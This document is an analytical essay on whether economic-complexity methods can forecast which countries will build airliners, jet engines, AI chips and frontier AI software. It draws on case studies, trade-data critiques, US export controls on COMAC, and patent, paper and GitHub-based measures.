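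Canada is the easiest case and so the least informative. It built thousands of aircraft during the Second World War, and its government bought the two main aircraft manufacturers in the 1970s to keep them going. Bombardier later acquired both and launched a successful regional jet. Its next airliner, the C Series, cost so much that Bombardier gave Airbus control of the programme in 2018. Airbus still assembles the aircraft, now called the A220, in Quebec, so Canada kept the ability to make it but lost control of the design.

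Indonesia's effort began in 1976 under B. J. Habibie, an engineer who had worked in the German aircraft industry and later became president. The state company built a Spanish firm's transport aircraft under licence, developed a larger one with that firm, and then designed the N-250, a propeller airliner for about 50 passengers, on its own. The N-250 flew in 1995. During the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund required Indonesia to end state support for the company as a condition of its rescue, and the N-250 never finished certification.

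A density forecast would have predicted that Indonesia would not come to build aircraft. For the N-250 that would have been correct, but the reason may not have been, because the money ran out before anyone could learn whether the aircraft would sell. The jointly developed transport did reach production, and several foreign air forces bought it.

Japan is the method's more serious failure. It ranks at or near the top in economic complexity, and Japanese companies make about a third of the structure of Boeing's 787, including the wings. Mitsubishi launched its regional jet in 2008 and planned to deliver the first in 2013. The aircraft, later renamed the SpaceJet, did not fly until 2015, and Mitsubishi cancelled it in 2023 without delivering one.

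Certification was a major reason Mitsubishi's SpaceJet failed. A manufacturer must prove to a regulator, with documentation, that every system is safe, even after plausible failures. No Japanese company had taken an airliner through that process since the 1960s. Mitsubishi had to redesign the wiring and the layout of electronic equipment after the aircraft had flown, and when it gave up the project it admitted it had not understood the process well enough. Japan was in much the same position as the invented country R, which made every product related to aircraft but might have lacked experience in certifying them. The main SpaceJet model also exceeded the weight limit for regional jets in US airlines' contracts with their pilots.

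China's government founded COMAC, its state airliner company, in 2008. By then the country specialised in so many products that ordinary density would have been fairly high for almost any product, including aircraft. COMAC's C919, which competes with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, entered service in 2023. Airlines had received 43 by the end of September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level*, 2026). That is well short of the 200 to 250 sales in the break-even estimate, and an aircraft of this size would probably need to sell more than that to break even.

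COMAC also needs foreign regulators to certify its aircraft to sell widely abroad, so a country can learn to make a safe aircraft and still be unable to sell it where the government won't certify it. European officials confirmed in January 2026 that they had flown the C919 as part of their checks. In June, NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that approval was still pending and that China was said to be holding up Airbus deliveries over it.

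### What the trade figures count

Global Times lists 42 of the 43 C919s as going to three Chinese airlines. Export data leave out domestic sales, so China could build hundreds of airliners for its own airlines without raising its RCA in aircraft. A forecast of activation would then be scored as wrong even if China had succeeded in building airliners.

An RCA can also mislead about countries that do export. Luna and colleagues put Germany among the countries with "emerging" aerospace industries in the 1990s, although a German company flew the first jet aircraft in 1939. Germany's aerospace exports were large, but so were its exports of almost everything else, which kept its RCA down. France's RCA rose from 2.1 in 1992 to 5.6 in 2012, although France was already a leading planemaker in 1992. France also imports many components for final assembly, and complete aeroplanes and helicopters make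 up almost 65 percent of its aerospace exports. As with chips, export figures count the full value of the finished product, including the imported parts.

No single customs code covers the industry either, so Luna and colleagues built their own category from codes for aircraft, engines, tyres, seats and instrument clocks. The engine code they used includes gas turbines for power stations, so a country that exports those can look like an aerospace exporter. Some governments keep military trade confidential or record it under "special transactions", which hides the part of the industry where many countries learn to build aircraft.

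Aircraft are so expensive that a few sales can make a small country look specialised. Suppose aircraft are 1 percent of world exports and a country exports $5 billion of goods a year. The country reaches an RCA of 1 with $50 million of aircraft exports, which could be two used jets sold by its airline. The next year its RCA may be zero. Luna and colleagues' data include re-exports, so the figures don't separate those jets from new ones.

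Leasing also distorts the trade data because an airliner's owner is often in a different country from the airline. Under international guidelines, statisticians should record trade in aircraft when ownership changes, not when the aircraft crosses a border. Ireland, where many of the largest leasing companies are based, can therefore record imports and exports of airliners built and operated elsewhere. An analyst could reduce these errors by averaging several years of data and excluding used aircraft. Counting certified designs and deliveries by manufacturer would avoid most of the errors.

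### Buying the engine

All five countries put imported engines in the aircraft they were trying to sell. Luna and colleagues name four companies that dominate airliner engines: GE and Pratt & Whitney in the United States, Rolls-Royce in Britain and Safran in France. Russia also makes its own engines, but far more countries can build an airframe than an engine.

The difficulty of making a jet engine's turbine blades explains much of the difference. The blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal, run cooling air through channels inside it and coat the surface with ceramic. Small casting flaws can shorten a blade's life, and engineers learn how blades fail from data gathered over millions of hours in service, which a newcomer lacks even if it buys the machines to make them.

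Based on density, we would probably have expected Germany, Japan and Italy to be the next makers of large airliner engines. All three export precision machinery and have companies that make important engine parts. This has been true for decades, but none has a company that leads the design and sale of a large airliner engine. Their companies are partners in other companies' engines, which gives them a share of the profits without the full cost and risk. A country can therefore keep a high density for a product without entering, because its companies have found a better option.

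France needed an American licence to enter the market for large airliner engines. Safran's predecessor, Snecma, already made engines for French fighters when it agreed to develop an airliner engine with GE. The American government at first refused to license GE's contribution, which came from a bomber engine, but relented after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed it in 1973. The joint venture, CFM International, later produced one of the best-selling jet engines in history. Its success required French skill in engines, but also an American decision that nobody could have predicted from French export figures.

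A planemaker that buys its engines doesn't need the hardest capability involved in building an aircraft, much as Taiwan could start fabricating chips without designing them. Engines also make up nearly 30 percent of an airliner's cost, according to Luna and colleagues, so aircraft exports can make a country look able to build engines when it has had to buy them.

### Has copying become harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the security researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that latecomers cannot close a military gap cheaply by copying the leader, and China's trouble with engines is one of their main examples. Weapons have become exponentially more complex, they say, so a copier must now make a great many components work together at the limit of what each can do. That takes a whole system of production that the copier does not have. In their view, this added complexity has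 more than cancelled out the help that imitators get from globalisation and better communications.

Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (War on the Rocks), the Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Small shortfalls also matter more than in most products. The Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

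*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* rests on two cases. Germany had a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought about three years after the British ship entered service in 1906. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged it still inferior. The longer delay fits their argument that complex weapons are harder to copy, but Germany in 1906 was roughly Britain's industrial equal, while China in 2005 was far poorer than the United States and had a much weaker aircraft industry. China might therefore have taken longer to copy a simple weapon too.

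China has made progress since. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines, but in 2021 China publicly displayed the aircraft with Chinese engines from a family it had been developing since the 1980s. More than 30 years is slow, which supports the Gillis' view that catching up takes a long time. But China's progress also means that the gap in 2019 was poor evidence of where it would be a few years later. It is hard to judge from public information how the engines compare with American ones in durability and performance.

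Countries can also acquire tacit knowledge without stealing it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) found that American and European aerospace companies had passed technology and know-how to Chinese firms through lawful commercial deals, including joint ventures in China. The committee, which is part of the US House of Representatives, wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress the harm. Still, engineers can learn things from working beside experienced colleagues that they couldn't learn from stolen blueprints. IDB's *Aerospace Industry Current Status and Trends of the Global Value Chain* also lists offset agreements, in which a seller gives work or technology to the buyer's country, as a tool for technological catch-up.

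If the Gillis are right, density mismeasures distance and also doesn't account for an industry becoming harder to enter over time. Proximities come from countries that entered an industry in the past, so they make a product look easier to reach than it now is when it needs more capabilities each decade. Brazil began with a propeller aircraft from the 1960s, and a country that copied its path today would face stricter certification and much stronger competitors.

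### The engine restrictions of 2025

In late May 2025, the United States briefly suspended licences for suppliers to COMAC, including licences for the foreign engines that China's C919 and smaller C909 depend on. Air Data News' *GE engines for Chinese jets from COMAC are once again authorized* describes this as apparent retaliation for China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The Commerce Department told Reuters only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance.

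The ban lasted about five weeks and also stopped parts from Honeywell and RTX, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Washington lifted it in early July after the two governments reached an agreement on rare earths. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries had resumed (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*, 2025).

The episode confirmed that COMAC had no ready replacement for the C919's engine. AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale Of Airliner Engines To China* calls the dependence total and reports that analysts expected China to speed up work on its own engines. Five weeks was much too short to show whether China could have built a substitute or how long that would have taken. The restriction ended because China had something to bargain with, not because its engineers had caught up, so even a good forecast of Chinese engine-making would not have predicted how long the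 ban would last.

COMAC's output has remained low. It had delivered 21 C919s by June 2025 and 43 by the end of September 2026, or 22 in about 15 months, although it had planned to produce 50 in 2025 alone. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that deliveries fell 35 percent in 2026 and links this to restricted access to Western engines and avionics. It also mentions immature programmes and limited production capacity. Because these problems occurred together, the delivery figures can't show how much of the shortfall American policy caused.

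Washington further restricted the supply of aircraft parts to China in the autumn of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*, a Reuters report from 1 October, says that the Commerce Department was slowing licences for aircraft parts and limiting shipments to COMAC to keep it from stockpiling them. Officials had also drafted a rule that would cover landing gear and even hydraulic fluid. The German aviation site airliners.de reported on 12 October, in *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac* (2026), that it was not known whether the limits applied to engines. The wider trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027.

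The House committee concluded that American limits alone would not deny China many Western technologies, because companies in allied countries would sell them instead. That is plausible for parts that several countries make, but much less plausible for the C919's engine, the LEAP-1C, which CFM builds with technology from both GE and Safran. The closest Western alternative comes from Pratt & Whitney, another American company, so European suppliers could not easily provide a replacement without American consent.

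## What do they say about AI chips and hardware?

Researchers have now calculated densities for AI hardware, though those for early chipmaking or aircraft still have to be reconstructed. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on their exports of 103 goods that help to make or run AI systems, and on how related the rest of these goods are to what each country already exports. It appears to be the first direct application of economic complexity methods to AI hardware. In 2023 Japan scored highest for present specialisation and China for potential. Neither score is a forecast or shows which countries can make leading AI chips.

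*AI specialization for pathways of economic diversification* (Mishra, Koopman and colleagues, 2023), the one close predecessor, linked private investment in 29 kinds of AI to the goods and services that countries exported later. A forecast of who will make AI hardware needs links in the opposite direction, from other industries to AI.

### How the two scores work

The 103 goods come from a list in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *World Trade Report 2025*. The list runs from silicon and specialised gases through chips and chipmaking machines to servers and network equipment. Moon and colleagues combined it with export data for 228 economies and 5,047 products from 2007 to 2023.

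They first rescaled the Product Complexity Index so that the least complex product in world trade scores 0 and the most complex scores 1. A country's raw score is the sum of these values over the listed goods in which it specialises:

$$F_c = \sum_{p \in A} M_{cp}\, q_p, \qquad AECI_c = \frac{F_c - \text{mean of } F}{\text{standard deviation of } F}$$

$A$ is the list of goods, $q_p$ is a good's rescaled complexity, and $M_{cp}$ is 1 if the country specialises in the good and 0 if it doesn't. The second formula gives the AI Economic Complexity Index (AECI), the number of standard deviations a country's raw score is above or below the average. The 2023 average covers 162 economies. Japan specialised in 64 goods with an average complexity of 0.691, for a raw score of 44.2. China specialised in 66, but its raw score was lower, at 41.1, because their average complexity was only 0.623.

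The score for potential covers the listed goods in which a country does not yet specialise. It multiplies the country's relatedness density for each good by the good's complexity, and averages the results:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{|V_c|} \sum_{p \in V_c} \omega_{cp}\, q_p$$

$V_c$ is the set of remaining goods and $\omega_{cp}$ is the density. Standardising $G_c$ in the same way gives the AI Economic Complexity Potential (AECP). The density depends on everything the country specialises in, so exports of cameras or car parts can also raise it.

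### The 2023 rankings

The first five rows of the table are the five economies with the highest AECI. South Korea and Italy are there for comparison.

| Economy | Goods specialised in | Average complexity | AECI (present) | Goods remaining | AECP (potential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.691 | 4.00 | 39 | 1.52 |
| China | 66 | 0.623 | 3.67 | 37 | 4.14 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.654 | 3.54 | 42 | 3.38 |
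| United States | 53 | 0.656 | 2.99 | 50 | 1.92 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.666 | 2.98 | 51 | 0.84 |
| South Korea | 40 | 0.692 | 2.24 | 63 | 0.80 |
| Italy | 35 | 0.629 | 1.64 | 68 | 3.44 |

The United States ranks fourth even though the 103 listed goods together make up a smaller share of its exports than of world exports (an RCA of 0.86). The AECI doesn't measure how far a country exceeds the cutoff for each good, so 53 modest specialisations count for more than a huge lead in a few goods.

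Moon and colleagues also rank the remaining goods for each country. South Korea's top candidate is optical instruments for inspecting chips, with a density of 0.257 and a complexity of 0.825. Vietnam's is memory chips, with a density of 0.163 and a complexity of 0.756. Multiplying density by complexity gives scores of 0.21 for South Korea and 0.12 for Vietnam. They stress that these scores only rank the candidates and are not probabilities of entry.

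The South Korean suggestion is plausible, since the country has many chip plants that buy such instruments. Vietnam's is harder to interpret. Vietnam bought $16.6 billion of South Korean chips in 2024, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025). It also has a growing chip-packaging industry and much of Samsung's phone assembly. It could become a specialised exporter of memory by packaging Korean silicon without fabricating its own, much as Malaysia became a chip exporter.

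### Mostly a count of goods

Across the 162 economies, the raw present score has a correlation of 0.997 with a count of the listed goods in which a country specialises. Weighting the goods by complexity puts Japan ahead of China but otherwise makes little difference. Among the seven economies in the table, the highest average complexity is only about a tenth above the lowest, while the highest count is nearly twice the lowest.

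A count gives a processor roughly the same weight as a pump. The figures in the table imply that one AECI point equals about 9.4 points of raw score, so losing a good with a complexity of 0.7 would lower a country's AECI by about 0.07. If Taiwan stopped exporting processors and nothing else changed, its AECI would fall from 2.98 to about 2.90, even though the world would lose most of its supply of leading AI chips. Taiwan's score might even rise, because RCA compares shares and every other good would then make up more of its exports.

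Tacchella and colleagues found that ordinary density mostly reflects how many products a country exports, and the potential score (AECP) probably has the same problem. Italy exports an unusually wide range of goods, from packaging machines to shoes, and has the second-highest AECP. Taiwan and South Korea export a narrower range and have the lowest scores of the seven. Moon and colleagues do not report how closely AECP follows overall export diversity, although they could easily check.

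Averaging over the remaining goods can also lower a country's score when it enters a new one. A country with three goods left, whose densities multiplied by complexity are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, has an average of 0.15. If it enters the first, its average falls to 0.10, unless the new export makes the other two much more related to what the country already does. This may partly explain Japan's modest AECP, since Japan already specialises in so many of the listed goods.

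The list may not describe a single capability. When Moon and colleagues drew a product space with only its strongest links, the 103 goods fell into 27 of its 71 clusters, and 46 of them had no link to any other good on the list. The goods are somewhat related, since their average proximity to one another is 0.21, compared with 0.14 among all other goods. But a country's strength in one part of the list is weak evidence of its strength in another.

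### Did early potential predict later gains?

Moon and colleagues compared potential in 2007–2011 with changes by 2019–2023 in 141 economies, adjusting for each economy's ECI, income per person and starting level. Economies with more potential saw a larger rise in the share of AI-enabling goods in their exports. Raw potential that was 0.05 higher was associated with an extra rise of about 0.8 percentage points. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 90 tries (p = 0.011). The result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes.

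But a country can raise its export share without learning to make anything new, by selling more of the same chips or charging more for them. The number of listed goods in which it specialises is a better measure of capability diffusion, but potential had no statistically significant link with that number (p = 0.13) or with changes in the AECI (p = 0.29). The estimate for specialisations is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. A 0.05 higher potential was associated with about 0.8 more specialisations (95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 fewer to 1.9 more).

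These regressions describe past changes, and Moon and colleagues did not test them out of sample. They also used one average per country, so the results can't show whether countries entered the particular goods that ranked highest for them. The suggestions for South Korea and Vietnam therefore come from a ranking that nobody has checked. The paper does not seem to have been revised as of early December 2026.

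An analyst could test the ranking with the same data by ranking each country's candidates using exports up to 2018 and checking which it had entered by 2023. The test would cover at most about 15,000 pairs of a country and a listed good in which it doesn't specialise. At the 0.6 percent activation rate that Albora and colleagues found for all products, fewer than 100 pairs would activate in five years. That might be enough to learn whether the ranking predicts better than past RCA across the whole list, but not whether it works for memory chips.

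### What is on the list

Only four of the 104 codes on the WTO's list are for finished integrated circuits. Most of the others are for parts and supplies that chip plants use. The code for women's track suits and similar garments is on the list because it also covers cleanroom suits. The list includes plastic boxes because that code covers chip trays, and taps because they control corrosive fluids. It also includes oxygen and laptops. Moon and colleagues have 103 codes, probably because they used an older edition of the customs code. The WTO's page for the list, *AI-Enabling Products* (2025), offers only the 2017 and 2022 editions.

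The WTO gives a reason for each product code on its list, but the trade figures include everything under the code, even goods that have other uses. A country's sportswear exports can therefore count towards its AI hardware exports. The WTO took many of the codes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's comments on a US tariff investigation. The association had a reason to name every input that a tariff might make more expensive, however minor. Some of the explanations also look like clerical errors. The WTO describes thyristors, which are power switches, as LEDs for displays, and optical-fibre cables as capacitors.

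The list is so broad that exports of these goods came to $2.82 trillion in 2023. By comparison, worldwide sales of all semiconductors were $627 billion in 2024, according to Miller. The goods already made up 11.3 percent of world exports in 2007, long before anyone trained a large language model, and 12.4 percent in 2023. Most of this trade is evidently in ordinary electronics and industrial supplies.

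The list also leaves out the large transformers that connect a data centre to the grid and the gas turbines that can power it, though it includes small transformers for factory equipment. Because customs data exclude software, a country could import a million AI chips and train a frontier model on them without any change in its AECI.

The 2023 rankings may also be out of date already. *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9% as AI boom offsets* (Keaten, 2026) reports WTO figures showing that the value of trade in AI-enabling goods grew 16 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 67 percent higher than a year earlier. When world trade in some goods grows that fast, a country can lose its specialisation in them even if its exports of them stay level.

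### Can a product code identify a leading AI chip?

The trade codes that countries share are too coarse to identify AI chips. The code for processors covers both Nvidia AI chips and washing machine controllers. Many AI chips cross borders on circuit boards or inside servers, under codes that also cover ordinary computer parts. According to World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade in chips and computers from 2000 onward, the codes it uses can't separate AI chips from those in ordinary PCs.

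American officials faced this problem in January 2026, when the United States put a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines these chips by three customs codes, all on the WTO's list, and by technical limits. One group, which includes Nvidia's H200, has a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A second set of limits covers faster chips. Goods under the three codes that meet neither set are exempt from the new tariff.

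So a customs service can identify particular AI chips if it asks importers for specifications. But these limits apply only to American imports, and calculating RCA requires export data from every country under the same definition.

Even with better product codes, trade data would still count re-exports, which made Hong Kong the largest chip exporter in 2023. By Miller's figures, it exported $194 billion of chips and Taiwan exported $166 billion. Trade data also don't count chips inside phones, cars and other products as chips. Miller estimates US net imports of these chips at about $50 billion a year.

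Records of chip plants avoid several of these errors. OECD's *The chip landscape* uses a database of 1,433 plants, most of them already in production, and sorts their capacity by type of chip. As of September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic, meaning processors and similar chips with features nominally smaller than 20 nanometres. The United States could process 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. All three figures count wafers converted to a common size. Japan, which has the highest AECI, was not in the top five for advanced logic capacity. Its high score probably comes more from materials, instruments and chipmaking equipment.

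The plant records also suggest that the processor code covers two fairly separate industries. Of the 48 plants that can make advanced logic chips, 96 percent make nothing else, while most plants that make older logic chips can also make other types. The 20-nanometre cutoff for advanced logic is still too loose to isolate the newest AI chips, which are made with processes below 6 nanometres that require ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The OECD relies on commercial estimates and warns that they probably understate China's capacity.

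Another approach is to map organisations instead of goods. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records relationships between companies and other organisations involved in AI, and uses them to look for chokepoints. This could show that a country's server exports depend on a single foreign supplier, which can't be seen in export totals. The map is incomplete, though, and it doesn't estimate which countries will enter next.

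For the next few years, construction plans are probably a better guide to chipmaking than density, because companies have already chosen the sites and in many cases started building. The planned and unfinished plants on the OECD's list would add advanced logic capacity of 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan, and would bring Japan into the top five. Companies often delay, shrink or cancel these plans, and the list leaves out countries where nobody has yet proposed a plant.

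## Can the methods be extended to researchers and software?

A frontier developer needs software and people to write it, but customs records cover neither. Economists have tried to fill the gap by applying the same mathematics to patents, scientific papers, computer code and jobs. These sources reveal abilities that trade data miss, but there is little evidence yet that they forecast better than exports do. Including researchers also creates a new problem, because the methods assume that a country's capabilities stay in place, but researchers can move abroad.

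### The same table with different columns

The methods require only a table with countries in the rows and activities in the columns. For patents, each column is a type of technology, and each cell counts the patents of inventors who live in that country. For papers, the columns are scientific subjects; for code, they are programming languages; and for occupations, they are job titles. The remaining steps, from RCA to relatedness density, are the same as for exports.

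| Source | What it shows that trade misses | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions, including those a country never exports | Trade secrets, and whether anyone uses the invention |
| Papers | Research skill, even where there is little industry | Work that companies keep to themselves |
| Open-source code | Everyday programming skill, with little delay | Private code, and code on other platforms |
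| Occupations | Skills used in services and for the home market | Differences between people with the same job title |

Occupations are probably the least useful of the four for AI at present. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2024) points out that employment statistics use categories as broad as "software developers". Someone who has run a frontier training effort could share a job code with someone who maintains a shop's website.

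Patents and papers also allow a measure of relatedness that doesn't depend on countries. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, compare how often two technologies appear in the same patent with how often they would do so by chance. In essence, the calculation is

$$\text{relatedness}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{c_i\, c_j / N}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of patents that involve both technologies, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers that involve each, and $N$ is the total. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patents involve AI and 50 involve robots. Chance alone would put both in about 5 patents, so if 20 have both, the relatedness is 4.

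Because there are millions of patents, these similarities should be less noisy than those estimated from countries' exports. But two technologies can share a patent because products combine them, even if they need quite different skills. For example, a patent on a drone that recognises obstacles links drones to AI, though the company that builds the drone may not know how to train a large model.

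### Why AI is a "moonshot" for Europe

In June 2026, CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, published the largest recent application of these methods to AI. In *Mapping of Technology Specialisation, Complexity and Relatedness of the EU*, Balland and Renda (2026) used about 7 million patents, 250 million scientific publications and records of venture investment in start-ups, all from 2010 onwards. They compared countries in 15 technologies, including AI, generative AI, semiconductors and cloud computing. They counted two technologies as related if they often appeared in the same patent, paper or funded start-up.

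The study then plots each technology on a chart for each country, with relatedness density on the horizontal axis and complexity on the vertical axis. Balland and Renda measure complexity by how quickly a technology's presence drops off outside the leading places. A complex technology with a high density is an "optimal investment", and one with a low density is a "moonshot", meaning high risk and high return. In each of the six economies below, AI and generative AI share a category.

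| Economy | AI and generative AI | Other findings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Optimal investment | Specialised in AI patents |
| India | Optimal investment | Specialised in AI patents and papers, little venture capital |
| South Korea | Optimal investment | 7.9% of world AI patents, specialised in papers |
| European Union | Moonshot | 10.75% of patents, 16.7% of papers, about 7% of venture capital |
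| Japan | Moonshot | 11.5% of patents, 2.4% of papers, under 1% of venture capital |
| United Kingdom | Moonshot | Not specialised in AI papers or venture capital |

The European Union publishes more AI papers than the United States, which has 14.4 percent of the total. The EU is much weaker in patents, where the United States has 29.3 percent, and in venture capital, where the United States has 68.5 percent. The study seems to place technologies on the chart by patents alone and to show papers and investment only through the colours of the points. If so, scientific research could move AI out of Europe's moonshot category only by leading to more patents in related fields.

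Japan has a larger share of the world's AI patents than South Korea, yet AI is a moonshot for Japan and an optimal investment for South Korea. This can happen because specialisation is measured relative to a country's total patents. Japanese companies patent so much in other fields that digital technologies can be a modest part of the total, while India's smaller stock of patents is concentrated in software. A country can therefore look well placed for AI partly because it patents little in other fields.

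The labels also depend on how technologies are divided into categories. Balland and Renda have a separate category for computer vision, natural language processing and object recognition, which counts as an optimal investment for both the European Union and the United Kingdom. Much of what frontier models do is process language, so the same model could fall into a category labelled a moonshot or one labelled an optimal investment.

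Some of the results are unreliable for other reasons. The study's summary table lists AI as a British technological specialisation, but its chapter on Britain calls AI a moonshot and finds no specialisation in AI papers or investment. One part of the study ranks Singapore first in venture investment in generative AI, which Balland and Renda attribute partly to start-ups that register there but work elsewhere. Another table ranks the United States first. The investment data also leave out research spending inside large companies, which is how Google and Meta pay for their models.

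The choice of patent records matters even more. Balland and Renda give China 27.5 percent of AI patents, slightly less than the United States. Stanford HAI gives China 74 percent of those granted in 2024 and the United States 12 percent. The years differ, but the gap is probably mainly because Stanford HAI includes patents that apply only in China, while Balland and Renda use European and international applications. But American patents receive 52 percent of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, and Chinese patents receive 30 percent.

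Balland and Renda wanted to guide investment and didn't test whether past moonshots had failed more often than optimal investments. Older patents allow a rough check. Leusin and colleagues searched patent filings from 1974 to 2018 for AI techniques and found 42,971, more than 92 percent of them from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. They identified four fields at the core of AI throughout that period: computer technology, control, measurement, and IT methods for management.

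Between 1974 and 1988, Japan specialised in all four fields and the United States in none. By 2004–2018, the United States specialised in three, and Japan had lost its specialisation in at least three. A forecaster relying on these fields in 1988 would have expected Japan to lead in AI and had little reason to pick the United States.

At a finer level, Leusin and colleagues found more continuity. When a country specialised in one part of AI, it usually already specialised in that type of technology in general. The exceptions were rare and seldom lasted, although South Korea kept an early lead in speech analysis. The evidence covers ten patent classes in four countries that became leading AI patenters, so it can't show how many other countries had the right background but didn't become leaders.

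### Forecasting from programming languages

Code is closer than patents to what an AI developer produces. Juhász and colleagues used data from GitHub, the largest site where programmers share open-source code. The data show how many developers in each country uploaded code in each programming language between 2020 and 2023. Developers were located by internet address. After cleaning, the data covered 163 countries and 150 languages.

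Programmers usually combine several languages, so the researchers grouped those that often appear in the same project. They measured the similarity of two languages, $l$ and $l'$, as

$$s_{ll'} = \frac{c_{ll'}}{\sqrt{c_l}\sqrt{c_{l'}}}$$

where $c_{ll'}$ counts the projects that use both languages and $c_l$ and $c_{l'}$ count those that use each. They gave every project the same total weight, so that a project with thirty languages would not dominate. This produced 59 bundles, such as Python with Jupyter Notebook for data science. The researchers then calculated RCA, complexity and density for the bundles exactly as others do for exports.

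The resulting software ECI shares about 58 percent of its variation with the trade version but also adds information. Russia, which exports mostly raw materials, scores 0.87 for software and 0.11 for trade on a scale from −1 to 1. Such differences are a good reason to include code when judging which countries could develop AI.

Forecasting is harder. Juhász and colleagues counted a country as entering a bundle if it was not specialised in it in 2020 and 2021 but was in 2022 and 2023. Of 764 candidates, 42 became entries, a rate of 5.5 percent. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in density raised the chance of entry by 7.2 percentage points, to between 12 and 13 percent.

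That estimate comes from a model that also adjusts for each country's and each bundle's average rate of entry. A forecaster wouldn't know those averages in advance, since they come from the same outcomes the model explains. In the simplest model, which uses density alone, the same increase adds about 2.6 percentage points, bringing the chance to about 8 percent, and density explains only 1.3 percent of the variation. These are regressions on past changes, and the paper doesn't test them out of sample. With 42 entries in the data, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

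Density also helped to explain which specialisations countries lost, since they were less likely to lose those closely related to their others. Russia lost several, which Juhász and colleagues link to the emigration of software developers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If they are right, emigration can shrink a country's software capabilities within two years.

The main weakness of GitHub data for frontier AI is that the most valuable code is private. A country could have thousands of Python programmers but nobody who has trained a large model, and the data would not distinguish it from a country that has both. The data also miss developers who use other platforms, which probably matters most for China.

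### When science does not become technology

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, put trade, patents and science in a single network in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2024*. The network covers 154 countries from 2001 to 2020 and 626 fields, of which 169 are scientific, 172 technological and 285 productive. Two fields are close if the same countries specialise in both more often than would be expected by chance. A country's optics research and its instrument exports can therefore both raise its density for optical patents.

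WIPO also changed the definition of specialisation. A country counts as specialised in a field if its RCA is above 1 and its output is not tiny, or if it is one of the world's largest producers in the field, whatever its RCA. The second condition corrects for RCA ignoring size, but it means that density adds little to a forecast of what China will do next. By 2017–2020 China specialised in all the scientific fields and 94 percent of the technological ones, so its density must be close to 1 for almost every field.

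China specialised broadly in science before it did so in technology. In 2001–2004 it specialised in 73 percent of scientific fields but only 16 percent of technological ones. Broad specialisation in science does not always lead to the same in technology, as India and South Korea show. Both specialised in about 40 percent of scientific fields in 2001–2004 and in just under 70 percent by 2017–2020. Over the same period South Korea went from about 40 to 83 percent of technological fields, and India from 9 to 21 percent. A forecast based only on the breadth of their science would have been about the same for both countries.

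WIPO says that good science may lead to few inventions because scientists have little incentive to work with companies, the research is too theoretical to apply soon, or universities and companies work in different ways. The report also estimates "untapped potential", the patents a country would have if it turned its science into technology as advanced economies do. This estimate is more useful for finding an obstacle than for predicting that it will go away. Patents are also an imperfect measure of success, because surveys that WIPO cites suggest that applicants never use a third to a half of them commercially.

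The gap between papers and frontier models is even wider. By Stanford HAI's count, Europe published 11 percent of AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7 percent, but in 2025 Europe produced only two notable models and the United States produced 50. The paper shares are rough because 39 percent of the papers had no known country, but the error would have to be very large for paper counts to be a good guide to who builds models.

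The number of papers by companies alone among the 100 most-cited AI papers of the year also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, although companies still build nearly all notable models. A forecast trained on publications would mostly measure university research, since universities produced about two-thirds of the AI papers with known affiliations in 2024.

Publication counts can also reflect rules that have little to do with ability. Balland and Renda found that Indonesia had 35 percent of the world's papers on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, far ahead of any other country. They suggest this is partly because Indonesian universities require publications for doctorates and promotions.

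### Where AI researchers train and work

A forecaster might want to predict another input, skilled researchers, separately, as with chips. Without a count of people who have run a frontier training effort, the closest measure in Stanford HAI's report is the number of AI authors and inventors outside China. The United States had about 220,500 in 2025, followed by India with 50,500, Germany with 48,500, the United Kingdom with 34,400 and Canada with 31,500. South Korea had the highest share working on hardware, at 20 percent, which fits the idea that people's skills follow a country's industries.

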